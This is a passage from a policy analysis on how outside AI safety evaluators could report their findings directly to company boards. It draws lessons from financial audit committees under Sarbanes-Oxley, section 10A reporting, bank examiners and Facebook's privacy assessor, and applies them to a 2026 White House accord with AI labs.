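The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, company leaders agreed some with the administration's AI task force, whose chair is the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial reporting by listed companies, and the accord's combination of auditor and board committee would be familiar from that job. The White House published the commitments that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

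| What each company has undertaken to do | By |
| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring basic internal standards for those controls into force | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee on compliance | End of January 2027 |

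The board meeting is the only one of the five that companies merely "aim" to achieve. The whole timetable is also voluntary. The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

The deadlines also limit what the first meeting can achieve. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day has 31 days before the committee is due to meet. But Transluce's narrow assessment at OpenAI takes six weeks, and Apollo Research's takes four months. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting, so the auditor may have had no time to test whether anyone follows them.

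In January, the directors will probably be able to check that the company has hired an auditor, formed a team and written some standards. They are unlikely to have an outside finding on whether these measures work, unless the company appoints an evaluator that already knows the company. Anthropic had picked Accenture for safety evaluations before the accord, and OpenAI already has four embedded assessors, so those two companies could have findings sooner.

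As Stan points out, the timetable sets no deadline for an auditor to finish. A company could hire an auditor in December, hold a committee meeting in January and receive its first audit report in 2028 without missing a deadline. Probably no company plans such an embarrassing delay, but an ordinary dispute over access could easily hold up a report by several months.

The accord also contains no penalties, no mention of private sessions and no rule about who appoints the auditor. Desai sees a loophole in it. Brundage and colleagues had already proposed that a government-approved non-profit oversee AI auditors, with the power to set standards for them and withdraw their accreditation. They had also hoped for progress on alternatives to company-paid auditing by the end of 2026, the date by which companies have instead promised to hire their auditors.

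These omissions leave committees free to act very differently while their companies could still say they had kept their promise. Under the accord, one committee could choose the auditor itself, ask to receive the report on the same day as management and meet the auditor alone, which would amount to Arrangement 5. Another could let the chief executive choose a friendly firm and then read a summary.

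A committee that wants the stronger version can most easily ask for it before the company signs the auditor's contract. The contract could name the committee as a recipient of the report, set a delivery date and require the auditor to tell the committee about any refusal of access. If directors asked for these terms later, management would have to reopen an agreement with an auditor that had already started work.

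### What safety frameworks promise

Companies had made some related promises earlier in their safety frameworks, which twelve companies had published by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Anthropic and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to outside reviews of whether they complied with their frameworks, and OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls.

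Other promises were more conditional, and a company could keep them without ever using an outside evaluator. In the version that Homewood and colleagues examined, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with stated conditions under which the company must seek that input. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provides for outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

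The frameworks gave boards more power over decisions than over information. Under the versions Schuett discusses, Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its policy, and OpenAI's board could overrule management. These are substantial powers, but a board that hears only from management will seldom block a release that management has described as safe.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores were not only due to some companies lagging behind others.

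The criteria draw on the same group's view of good risk management, and Campos and Papadatos are among the authors, so another group might have scored the companies differently. The scores also measure what a company has put in writing, so a company could get no credit for thorough but undocumented board briefings and some credit for promising a committee that rarely meets. A written promise still has some value for direct reporting, because an evaluator can cite it when an executive says that the board doesn't need to see the report.

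### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest example of a board committee with power over a frontier developer's releases. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, then removed him and made the committee independent that September. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. These four still made up the committee in late 2025.

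OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and that the company's leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. The committee therefore had considerable power but received its information from the company's leadership, as in Arrangement 1.

The committee's formal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee became part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the company's other rules would permit it. Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an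 observer. The two boards otherwise had almost the same members at that point, so the committee was less separate from the business than its place in the Foundation might suggest.

Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever stopped a release, so its power to do so is difficult to judge from outside. A committee that never uses its veto may be weak, or management may be fixing problems in advance because it knows the veto exists.

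OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Transluce improved the information the committee receives, but Transluce's direct route to the committee is for unresolved disputes. An evaluator that got all the access it wanted and found something alarming would have no apparent right to meet the committee, although it would be strange for the committee to refuse.

This is probably closer to direct reporting than anything else a frontier company has publicly described in as much detail. To reach Arrangement 4, OpenAI would need to let each assessor send its report to the committee and meet its members without executives present, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The committee already has the power to act on what the assessors would tell it.

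### What the law requires

European rules come closest to addressing how information reaches a board. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and one way for them to show compliance is to follow a Code of Practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

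Under that chapter, a company makes a board committee or another independent body responsible for overseeing systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that such models might cause. It also assigns someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure this body that the company's processes for assessing and reducing that risk are adequate. External assurance supports that person "as appropriate". This resembles Schuett's model, in which the board relies mainly on internal audit, with support from outsiders.

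The Code has firmer requirements for using outside evaluators than for letting them speak to directors. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for an evaluator and not found one. They then send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, with any available reports from the outside evaluators. The AI Office could therefore have the evaluator's own report while the company's directors have only a summary. I doubt many boards would be comfortable with that once they knew, and it gives directors a simple argument for asking for the same report.

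The United States has no equivalent federal law. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. This would give the government its own evaluator, but it would tell officials more about a model than it would tell company directors.

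In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to undergo annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies most fully to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how their internal governance makes sure that staff carry out the framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. The law does not require an outside audit, so a developer could truthfully report that outside evaluators were not involved.

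The law does give employees a way to reach the board. A large developer must have a process for staff to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law anonymously, and it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face attack could have used such a process, and directors should then have seen their warning within about three months.

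An outside evaluator who found the same unmonitored tests would have no such right under SB 53. This is odd because the evaluator may have better evidence than an employee and risk less by reporting it. The legislature was most likely thinking about protecting whistleblowers, not about how boards get information. Extending the quarterly rule to evaluators' findings would take a small amendment, though three months is a long time to wait for an urgent finding.

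A company can already make direct reporting enforceable under existing California law. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company promised in its framework that evaluators would send their full reports to a board committee, a chief executive who withheld one would put the company in breach of the law. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

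The same rule may also discourage companies from making the promise, because breaking a promise in a framework could lead to a fine, while breaking a pledge made at the White House carries no penalty. The fine is tiny for a company of this size, so lawyers would probably worry more about an investigation and the publicity. If any of the six signatories copies the accord's promise of a board committee into its framework, that will be a better sign of commitment than the meeting in January.

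## How financial auditors came to report to audit committees

A frontier AI company can decide whether its evaluators report to the board, but a company listed on an American stock exchange must have a committee of independent directors appoint, pay and oversee its financial auditor (Arrangement 5). Other rules specify what the auditor must tell the committee and what it must do if nobody acts. These rules have probably made auditors harder to pressure, but executives still have a good deal of influence over them. Much of an auditor's leverage also comes from laws that have no equivalent for AI.

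### When executives chose the auditor

A financial auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's published accounts and gives investors its opinion of them. Before 2002, executives usually chose the firm, negotiated its fee and decided whether to replace it. The auditor often had to please the finance chief, who was responsible for the accounts. Many companies already had an audit committee, but it often just approved management's choice.

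Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid Arthur Andersen both to audit its accounts and to consult for it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in several industries, reports a widespread view that these fees and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a US Senate report, found that Andersen had told Enron's audit committee in 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high risk. The directors did not ask for a second opinion, but Andersen kept approving the accounts, so the warning can't have sounded very urgent. Direct access to directors does little good if the auditor is afraid to say plainly what is wrong.

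At WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, internal auditors helped expose a fraud by going directly to the audit committee. The company had inflated its profits by recording ordinary running costs as investments. Internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper found the entries in 2002. The finance chief asked Cooper to postpone the work, but she went to the chair of the audit committee, and WorldCom disclosed the fraud within weeks. A special committee of the board later reported that management had refused Andersen access to the company's main accounting ledger, and that Andersen had not told the audit committee.

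### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. EY (2017), one of the Big Four accounting firms, lists among its main effects that the independent audit committee, rather than management, became directly responsible for the auditor. The details are in section 301 of the Act, which now forms part of the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*:

- The audit committee appoints and pays the auditor, oversees its work and settles its disagreements with management over financial reporting. The auditor reports directly to the committee.
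- Every member of the committee is an independent director, who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company.
- The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers.
- The company has to pay for the auditor and those advisers, and the committee decides how much is appropriate.
- The committee sets up a way to handle complaints about the accounts, including anonymous ones from employees.

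The rule about money matters because a committee that had to ask the finance chief for a budget could have full legal power over the auditor and still be unable to pay for a thorough audit. The White House accord has no such rule, so an AI company could convene the committee it promised and give it no budget.

Congress enforced section 301 through the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to require the exchanges to refuse to list any company that did not comply, after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Losing a listing would seriously harm most companies. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* records that exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq had until December 2003 to adopt the rules, which took effect in 2004. Alphabet and Meta are listed, so each already has a committee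 that deals with an outside auditor in this way, though only about its accounts.

The Act also dealt with conflicts like Andersen's. An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit. The committee has to approve most other work in advance, and the partner who leads the audit must be replaced after five years. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief was on the firm's audit team for that company during the previous year.

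A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from building a company's monitoring system and then telling the directors how well it works. The rule would cause some trouble because the field has so few experts. For example, Goodfire, whose findings at OpenAI are mainly for the company's own researchers, might have to choose between helping those researchers and reporting on them.

### What the auditor has to tell the committee

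Section 204 of the Act requires the auditor to report to the audit committee on the company's most important accounting policies and any alternative treatments discussed with management. The auditor must explain what difference each alternative would make and which treatment it prefers. It must also pass on other important written communications with management, such as a list of errors the company has decided not to correct.

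For example, management might want to record all the revenue from a contract this year, while the auditor would prefer to spread it over five years. If accounting rules allow both, the auditor can approve the accounts but must still tell the committee that management chose the more flattering version. An AI evaluator with the same duty would have to show directors any milder wording that management had proposed in writing.

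A more detailed list comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator of auditors that the Act created. The PCAOB's *AS 1301*, its standard on communications with audit committees, covers several ways in which management can influence an audit without changing the final report:

| What the financial auditor tells the committee | What an AI evaluator could tell directors |
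| --- | --- |
| Significant disagreements with management, even if they have since resolved them | Management first denied that the monitoring had stopped |
| Significant delays, missing staff, withheld information and unreasonable restrictions | The company refused to let the evaluator interview the engineer on duty |
| Corrected errors that the company might not have found without the audit | Staff switched the monitor back on after the evaluator asked about it |
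| Signs that management's estimates are biased, even if each one is reasonable | Management read every ambiguous test result as reassuring |

The duty to report restrictions covers what went wrong at WorldCom. A similar duty would have required Apollo Research to tell OpenAI's directors about its disagreement with the company over the assessment's scope, whether or not it also complained in public.

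Before an audit begins, the auditor has to agree the terms with the audit committee and put them in a letter. If they can't agree, it must turn the job down. It should also tell the committee about any significant issues it discussed with management in connection with its appointment. Before issuing its report, the auditor has to discuss a draft with the committee, which gives directors a chance to have the wording explained.

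Executives can still present some matters to the audit committee, including accounting policies, important estimates and unusual transactions. The auditor can then say less about these matters if it took part in the discussion, confirmed that management's account was adequate and itself identified which policies it considers critical. The auditor must add anything management left out. This arrangement would suit AI companies well, because engineers often understand a model better than the evaluator does, and directors could hear from them without relying on their account alone.

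The standard has some gaps. It lets the auditor deliver many of these messages orally, provided it keeps a record of them, and it does not require a private session. The New York Stock Exchange's listing rules do require audit committees to meet separately with the auditor from time to time. Auditors also don't always follow the standard. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a staff bulletin aimed especially at firms that audit smaller companies, reminds auditors of their duties and describes deficiencies in their work.

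### What happens if nobody fixes the problem

An older law covers the case in which an auditor has warned the company and nobody has done enough about it. Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and it works as follows:

1. During an audit, the auditor learns that the company may have broken the law. It works out whether this is likely and what it could cost the company, including fines and damages.
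2. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee is adequately informed.
3. The auditor then considers whether the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, whether management and the board have failed to put it right in time, and whether that failure is likely to make the auditor qualify its opinion or resign. If the answer to all three is yes, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the full board.
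4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning does not release it from this duty.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until Tuesday to tell the SEC, and the auditor has until Wednesday to do so if the company doesn't. Resigning doesn't release the auditor from this duty. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it says in a report it sends to the SEC under this procedure, and the SEC can fine it for wilfully failing to send one.

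Until the third step, management can tell the committee about an illegal act, as long as the auditor makes sure that the committee knows enough. So for most illegal acts, section 10A guarantees only that the directors are informed. The auditor reports directly to the full board only when the usual route has failed.

The first two steps also apply to illegal acts that have no material effect on the accounts. An AI developer that went three weeks without the monitoring promised in its safety framework could be violating California's SB 53. If the developer were listed and its financial auditor came across the lapse during an audit, the auditor would probably have to make sure that the audit committee knew, unless the breach was clearly inconsequential. A safety evaluator who had investigated the same lapse would have no such duty. For a company the size of Alphabet, the procedure would then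 stop at the third step, because SB 53's fines are too small to have a material effect on its accounts.

### How often auditors have used section 10A

Auditors and companies rarely reach the last two steps. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission "Rule 10A-1"* puts the average at about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total. The SEC let its official approval to collect the reports expire in 2021 because it did not need approval for fewer than ten a year, according to its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025).

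The GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, looked at what happened to the early section 10A reports. The SEC had received 29 by May 2003. It had taken action against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, for example because the company had gone out of business or had corrected the problem after talking to the SEC. Section 10A reports were therefore usually worth a regulator's attention.

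The accounting profession's main professional body gave the GAO a flattering explanation for the low numbers. It said that management or the board usually deals with an illegal act once somebody brings it to their attention, so the auditor rarely has to go further. The SEC also believes that the procedure gives auditors leverage to make management correct illegal acts, which would mean that section 10A works mostly as a threat.

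Some auditors, however, did not report. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors it accused of failing to do so. Six had ended in settlements, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. Seven actions is a lot compared with 29 reports, especially since the SEC is unlikely to have discovered every auditor who kept quiet.

The SEC's enforcement cases also make the flattering explanation hard to fully accept. Enforcement staff told the GAO that they had processed about 600 cases in their last fiscal year, and that around 23% involved accounting or auditing. That is about 138 cases in one year, almost as many as all the section 10A reports in 29 years. Many of these cases would not have met the conditions for a report, and in others the auditor may have noticed nothing. But if auditors usually found serious illegal acts and companies usually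 corrected them, the SEC should have had fewer of these cases.

An AI company that copied this procedure would also struggle to judge how well it works. If its board received no emergency reports, management might be fixing every problem, or the evaluator might be missing problems or be afraid to report them. The company could learn more by recording each warning at the second step, when the evaluator first raises a problem, and what management did about it.

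### Whether executives kept their influence

The best-known study of whether audit committees protect auditors uses data from before 2002. In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (2003), Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal looked at troubled companies whose auditors had just warned, for the first time, that the company might not survive the coming year. Such warnings are very unwelcome to management, but companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards.

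This supports the main idea behind Arrangement 5. But Carcello and Neal did not assign committees to companies at random. A company that chooses independent directors may also have executives who take criticism better, in which case the committee would be only partly responsible for the result.

Later research found that the law had not ended management's influence over auditors. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors said that audit committees had become more active and capable since 2002, but many said that management still strongly influenced which audit firm the company hired or dismissed. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but auditors have good reason to know who influences those decisions.

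Matthew Beck and Elaine Mauldin tested the same question with audit fees in *Who's Really in Charge?* (2014). During the recession after the financial crisis, finance chiefs had good reason to cut costs, while audit committees had more reason to protect audit quality. Fees fell more at companies where the finance chief was powerful and less where the committee was. A lower fee doesn't always mean a worse audit, and power is hard to measure from outside. Still, if committees had full control of the fee, as Congress intended in section 301, the finance chief's power should have made little difference.

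A board committee at an AI company would probably have less control than these audit committees, because it would depend more on executives for technical advice. It could reduce that dependence by interviewing at least two candidates without executives in the room.

Raji and colleagues doubt that even a well-run committee goes far enough. They compare ten systems of third-party audit and class six, including American financial audit, as systems in which the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An audit committee is part of the company. They cite evidence, including studies of car inspections, that inspectors are more lenient when customers can choose them. Another study, of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, found that monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before.

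The strongest evidence cited on payment comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, which Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Audits were more accurate when the auditors' fees came from a common fund rather than from the company under audit. The trial is good evidence that auditors' independence can be improved. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone, because the researchers also assigned auditors to plants at random and had some of their readings rechecked.

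The review also found that financial auditors tended to do worse audits when a client had shown interest in buying other services from them later. This is a reason for caution about using consulting firms such as Accenture as evaluators, since they have plenty of other services to sell. According to the review, replacing the lead audit partner seemed to bring relatively few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change. An AI company probably loses more than it gains by changing evaluators often, because a new one would need months to learn how the company works.

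We can't easily tell how much the reporting line itself has improved audits. In the same 2002 law, Congress changed the reporting line, restricted auditors' consulting work and created a regulator for auditors, the PCAOB, so a simple comparison of audits before and after the law can't separate the effects. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. At least some of the improvement that people attribute to audit committees may therefore be due to PCAOB inspections.

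### Which parts of this AI evaluation has

Financial audit has settled standards, licensed auditors, a yearly cycle and legal liability. At the end of 2026, AI evaluation has very little of these, but reporting directly to the board depends on them less than one might expect.

| | Financial audit of listed companies | Frontier AI evaluation in 2026 | Does the direct line need it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
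| Settled standards | Yes | Early standards for evaluators, no agreed test of a safe company | Not to deliver a finding, but a clean report means less without them |
| Licensed auditors | Yes, under a regulator | No, only proposals | No, though directors have to check the evaluator's competence themselves |
| A regular cycle | Yearly | Mostly single assessments | No, but it needs delivery dates |
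| Legal liability | Lawsuits, fines and suspensions | Mainly the terms of each contract | No, but without it the evaluator has less to fear from keeping quiet |
| A legal duty to tell directors | Yes | No | Yes, or a contract that does the same job |
| An audit that the company can't do without | Yes | Not in the United States | No, but the evaluator has little leverage without it |

Standards for AI evaluators have made some progress. METR, Transluce and other evaluation organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as conflicts of interest, access and limits on publication. But Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how large a change in a model should trigger a new assessment, whereas financial auditors have established ideas of what counts as material. An evaluator can still report that a company went three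 weeks without monitoring, since it only has to compare what the company did with what it promised. A report that everything is fine is much harder to interpret without agreement on what the evaluator should have checked.

The lack of licences is a bigger problem for directors than for evaluators. A director who hires a financial auditor can rely on the PCAOB to have set minimum standards and inspected some of the firm's work. That protection can weaken. In September 2026 the PCAOB voted to ease its quality control standard for audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). Still, directors of AI companies have nothing comparable. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, but they estimate that only a few hundred people at specialist non-profits and government institutes evaluate frontier AI full time, so a strict licence might leave companies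 with almost nobody to hire.

A financial auditor has to speak to the audit committee before it issues its report, so management can't put off the conversation forever. AI models change too often for a yearly cycle, but an AI company could get the same benefit by tying the evaluator's report to an event, such as the decision to release a model.

Liability punishes auditors who keep quiet, but it can also scare off honest ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators, which usually have far less money than AI companies, might turn down work on the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. A company might, for example, sue over an honest finding that hurt its sales. Such a lawsuit seems less likely if the evaluator told only the directors, so reporting directly to them may be one of the safer ways to deliver bad news. The company could also promise in the contract not to sue over findings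 made in good faith.

The last row of the table shows what is probably the most important difference. A listed company needs an auditor's opinion on its accounts, so an auditor who resigns or refuses to give a clean opinion causes it serious trouble. When the GAO reviewed the system in 2003, a company whose auditor had left had five business days to disclose the departure and any disagreements between them, on a form that SEC staff reviewed. If Apollo Research quit evaluating OpenAI's models, no American law would stop OpenAI from releasing its next one. The European Code of Practice gives evaluators somewhat more leverage, but a company can usually look for another evaluator.

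An AI company could still require its evaluator by contract to tell the audit committee most of what financial auditors tell it. The contract could also copy the second and third steps of section 10A by requiring the evaluator to tell management about a problem and make sure the committee knows, then write to the full board if nobody has fixed it by an agreed date.

The last two steps are harder to copy, because they need someone outside the company who will act on the report. A company could partly replace them by promising in its safety framework to announce any evaluator's departure within five business days, and to disclose any unresolved disagreement over access or findings in the same announcement. For a large developer, SB 53 would make that promise enforceable. Management would then have a reason to settle the disagreement before the evaluator left, which is much of what the SEC believes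 section 10A achieves for financial auditors.

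## Regulators and appointed assessors who report to boards

American bank examiners send their most serious findings to the board as well as to management. At Facebook, a privacy assessor required by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) meets a committee of directors every quarter. The nuclear industry's own evaluators report to the chief executive instead. In all three cases, companies seem to have responded mainly to whoever could impose consequences for ignoring a finding. Telling the directors mattered most when the chief executive was part of the problem.

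| | Bank examiners | Facebook's privacy assessor | Nuclear peer evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets the serious findings | The board and management | A committee of independent directors, the company and the FTC | The chief executive |
| Do directors meet the outsider without executives? | They can ask to | Yes, every quarter | Not as a known routine |
| Who can act if the company doesn't | The examiners' own agency | The FTC | Other utilities, the insurer and the federal regulator |
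| Closest arrangement | 3 | 5 | 1 or 2 |

### What bank examiners tell directors

Examiners are government employees who inspect a bank's finances and controls. They work for the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks. When they find an important problem that the bank must correct, they issue a "matter requiring attention". The Fed also issues a more urgent version, a "matter requiring immediate attention", for problems such as a serious threat to the bank or an earlier criticism that the bank has neglected.

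Under the Federal Reserve's *Communication of Examination/Inspection Findings* (2008), examiners addressed their reports to the board, a board-level committee or senior management, as appropriate. The Federal Reserve's 2013 *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* dropped senior management from that list, so reports would generally go to the board or to a committee such as the audit or risk committee.

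The process that followed was quite strict:

1. The examiner describes the problem in a written report and sets a deadline. A standard sentence states that the board, its committee or the bank "is required to" act.
2. The board typically tells management to correct the problem and oversees the work.
3. The board replies to the Fed in writing, with what the bank has done or plans to do.
4. Examiners check the correction before they close the matter. If the bank has done too little, they can make the finding more urgent or consult the Fed's enforcement staff.

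This is Arrangement 3 with a compulsory reply. If an AI evaluator worked this way, the directors of the company with three unmonitored weeks would have to reply in writing about those weeks by a deadline, so they couldn't easily leave the finding in an appendix. But the 2013 guidance did not provide for private sessions, so executives could be present whenever directors discussed a finding with examiners.

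The Fed also told examiners to stop using a separate category of "observations" for minor points. It explained in a covering letter that it wanted directors to concentrate on real deficiencies. Examiners could still offer management advice in the body of a report, but had to issue a formal finding if they expected the bank to act.

### The plan to send findings to management first

Four years later, the Federal Reserve proposed to reverse much of this. Its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) would have examiners send most findings to senior management. Examiners would take a finding to the board first only if the weakness was in the board's own oversight, and would escalate other findings to the board if management failed to correct a serious problem. Management would keep the board informed of other matters according to a policy the board sets.

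After reviewing how bank boards worked for several years, the Fed concluded that supervisors had blurred the responsibilities of directors and executives, and that directors were spending too much time on demands unrelated to their main job. It found more than 170 expectations of boards in 27 of its own letters. Banking Exchange's *Reconsidering regulatory warnings* reported that boards had to sign off on management's response to every finding, and that a large bank might have 100 or more findings open at once.

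But the Fed also acknowledged in the proposal that directors are at a disadvantage because they depend on senior management for information. Making them depend on management for the examiners' findings too seems unlikely to have helped. Bank examiners would at least come back and notice if management had done nothing, but an AI evaluator with a six-week assignment may be gone by then, so sending its findings to management first would be riskier.

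The Fed did not adopt this plan when it finished its guidance on boards in February 2021. The guidance describes what effective boards do at banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. In an accompanying letter, the Federal Reserve (2021) reported that it had revised 12 of the 27 older letters, made nine inactive and kept six unchanged. Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021), a law firm's note from the following week, listed changes to how findings are communicated among the items still outstanding. In April 2026, Fed officials were still planning to amend the 2013 letter.

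The 2021 guidance did change the Fed's general message to directors. Mayer Brown expected it to reassure them that the Fed would not want them closely involved in running the bank. But the guidance also encouraged directors to look beyond management's reports. Gibson Dunn (2021), another law firm, noted that the Fed describes effective directors as talking to its senior supervisors. A director can therefore ask an examiner what is wrong, but a director who has heard only good news from management may see no reason to.

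### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank with about $200 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. That April, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

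Barr concluded that the full board had not received adequate information from management about the bank's risks and had not held management accountable for them. Management's updates did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity problems (difficulty in raising cash quickly) until November 2022. But the directors had other warnings, because examiners had criticised the board's own oversight earlier that year and their findings went to the board under the 2013 guidance. According to the review, the bank often treated supervisory findings as a compliance exercise.

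The examiners were also slow to use their power. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The directors had received warnings directly from an agency that could punish the bank, but had so far faced few consequences for ignoring them. I think this is the most discouraging case for anyone who expects direct reporting to work by itself.

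People have drawn opposite lessons from the failure. Barr blamed it partly on a shift towards lighter supervision, and reported that Fed staff had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions. The current leaders of the OCC and the FDIC think supervisors should concentrate on the most serious financial risks. In the preamble to a joint rule, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC argue that examiners applying the rule could have issued a finding in 2022 about the bank's vulnerability to higher interest rates.

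The 31 findings give some support to both views. A board with that many open findings may struggle to see which one could destroy the bank. But the examiners had also been slow to recognise the danger from interest rates. They had told the bank to expect a finding on how it modelled this risk, but had not issued it by the time the bank failed. A shorter list would have helped only if the examiners had included interest-rate risk on it.

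### Fewer findings for directors in 2026

Since the joint rule took effect on 2 November 2026, examiners can issue a matter requiring attention only if a bank has departed from prudent practice or broken a banking law. A departure from prudent practice qualifies only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or creates a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For violations of law, the agencies intend to use formal findings only if the violation is substantive, for example because it forms a pattern.

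Under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for its staff, the examiner in charge still sends these findings in writing to both the board and management. Wherever possible, the examiner also names the people responsible for the problem. If an executive summarised such a finding for the board, the directors would already have the original, which might name that executive.

The agencies now call smaller problems "supervisory observations", and OCC examiners generally send them to executives, telling the board only in exceptional circumstances. The bank doesn't have to present them to its directors or do anything about them. Examiners may not track the bank's response or turn an observation into a formal finding just because the bank ignored it.

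The Fed did not join the rule but has moved in the same direction through guidance. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told Fed staff to issue a formal finding on safety grounds only if the problem has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm". According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, formal findings still go to management and the board in a written report. But in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a guide for banks, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects most findings under the new standards to be observations. Directors will therefore still hear directly about the problems examiners classify as serious, but there will be fewer of them.

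Some commenters on the joint rule objected that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and that examiners could still raise weak procedures as observations. The OCC conceded that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it thought this unlikely. It accepted that risk in return for expected savings to banks of more than $100 million a year.

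An AI company shouldn't copy this threshold. Under a rule based on material financial harm, directors might not learn of three weeks without monitoring until something went wrong, because until then it would look like a lapse in procedure. "Any breach of a promise in the safety framework" would be a better test, and an evaluator could apply it without estimating the company's losses.

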